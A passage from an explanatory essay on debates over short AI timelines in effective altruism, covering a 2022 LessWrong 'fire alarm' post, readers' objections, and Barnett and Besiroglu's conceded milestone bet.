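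The effect on people's peace of mind is harder to weigh. Elmore thought timelines could be very frightening to newcomers without helping them act, but neither she nor her critics offered figures. Frightening people would be easier to justify if the timelines also gave them something useful to do.

### The alarm of April 2022

In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong urged the leaders of effective altruism to sound a "short-timelines fire alarm". After a week of striking papers, including ones on Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, its author put the chance that AI systems would be extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022) relayed the plea to readers outside the movement.

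The author wanted effective altruists to campaign for limits on computing power, first among the general public and then, after some criticism, among AI experts. One reader complained that the post had no plan and feared that the movement would waste its influence. Another expected governments to respond with hasty, badly aimed bans. Within days the author withdrew the call and apologised for a "rash and ill-conceived" post, but stood by the probability.

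Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu also worried that the movement's leaders would act hastily. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2022), they listed seven milestones, such as a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away. They offered to bet up to $1,000 at even odds that no more than one would happen before 2026. Barnett conceded the bet in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December.

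Their defeat shows how badly two well-informed sceptics had misjudged the pace of progress on tests, and Barnett later called the predictions "quite poor". It doesn't prove that the alarm was right. One reader pointed out that somebody could give AI a 30% chance of becoming dangerous and still decline the bet, and Barnett said the milestones fell well short of AGI.

The author's forecast window runs from April 2025 to April 2029, and it now looks more accurate than the reply from a reader who gave AGI less than a 10% chance within ten years. Three years after the post, one commenter concluded that it had been right and the objections wrong, and that effective altruism would plausibly be in a better position if it had begun campaigning when the post appeared. ChatGPT came out less than eight months after the post and made the public take AI much more seriously, so campaigners would have gained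 a short head start, which would have helped them only if they knew what to ask for.

If the chance of danger was 30%, sounding the alarm was worthwhile only if the good it would do when right was more than 2.3 times the harm it would do when wrong. Nobody could judge that without knowing what the leaders were supposed to do next. The movement's largest funder also had little reason to change its plans because of a 30% estimate, since Karnofsky thought even a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 justified urgent action.
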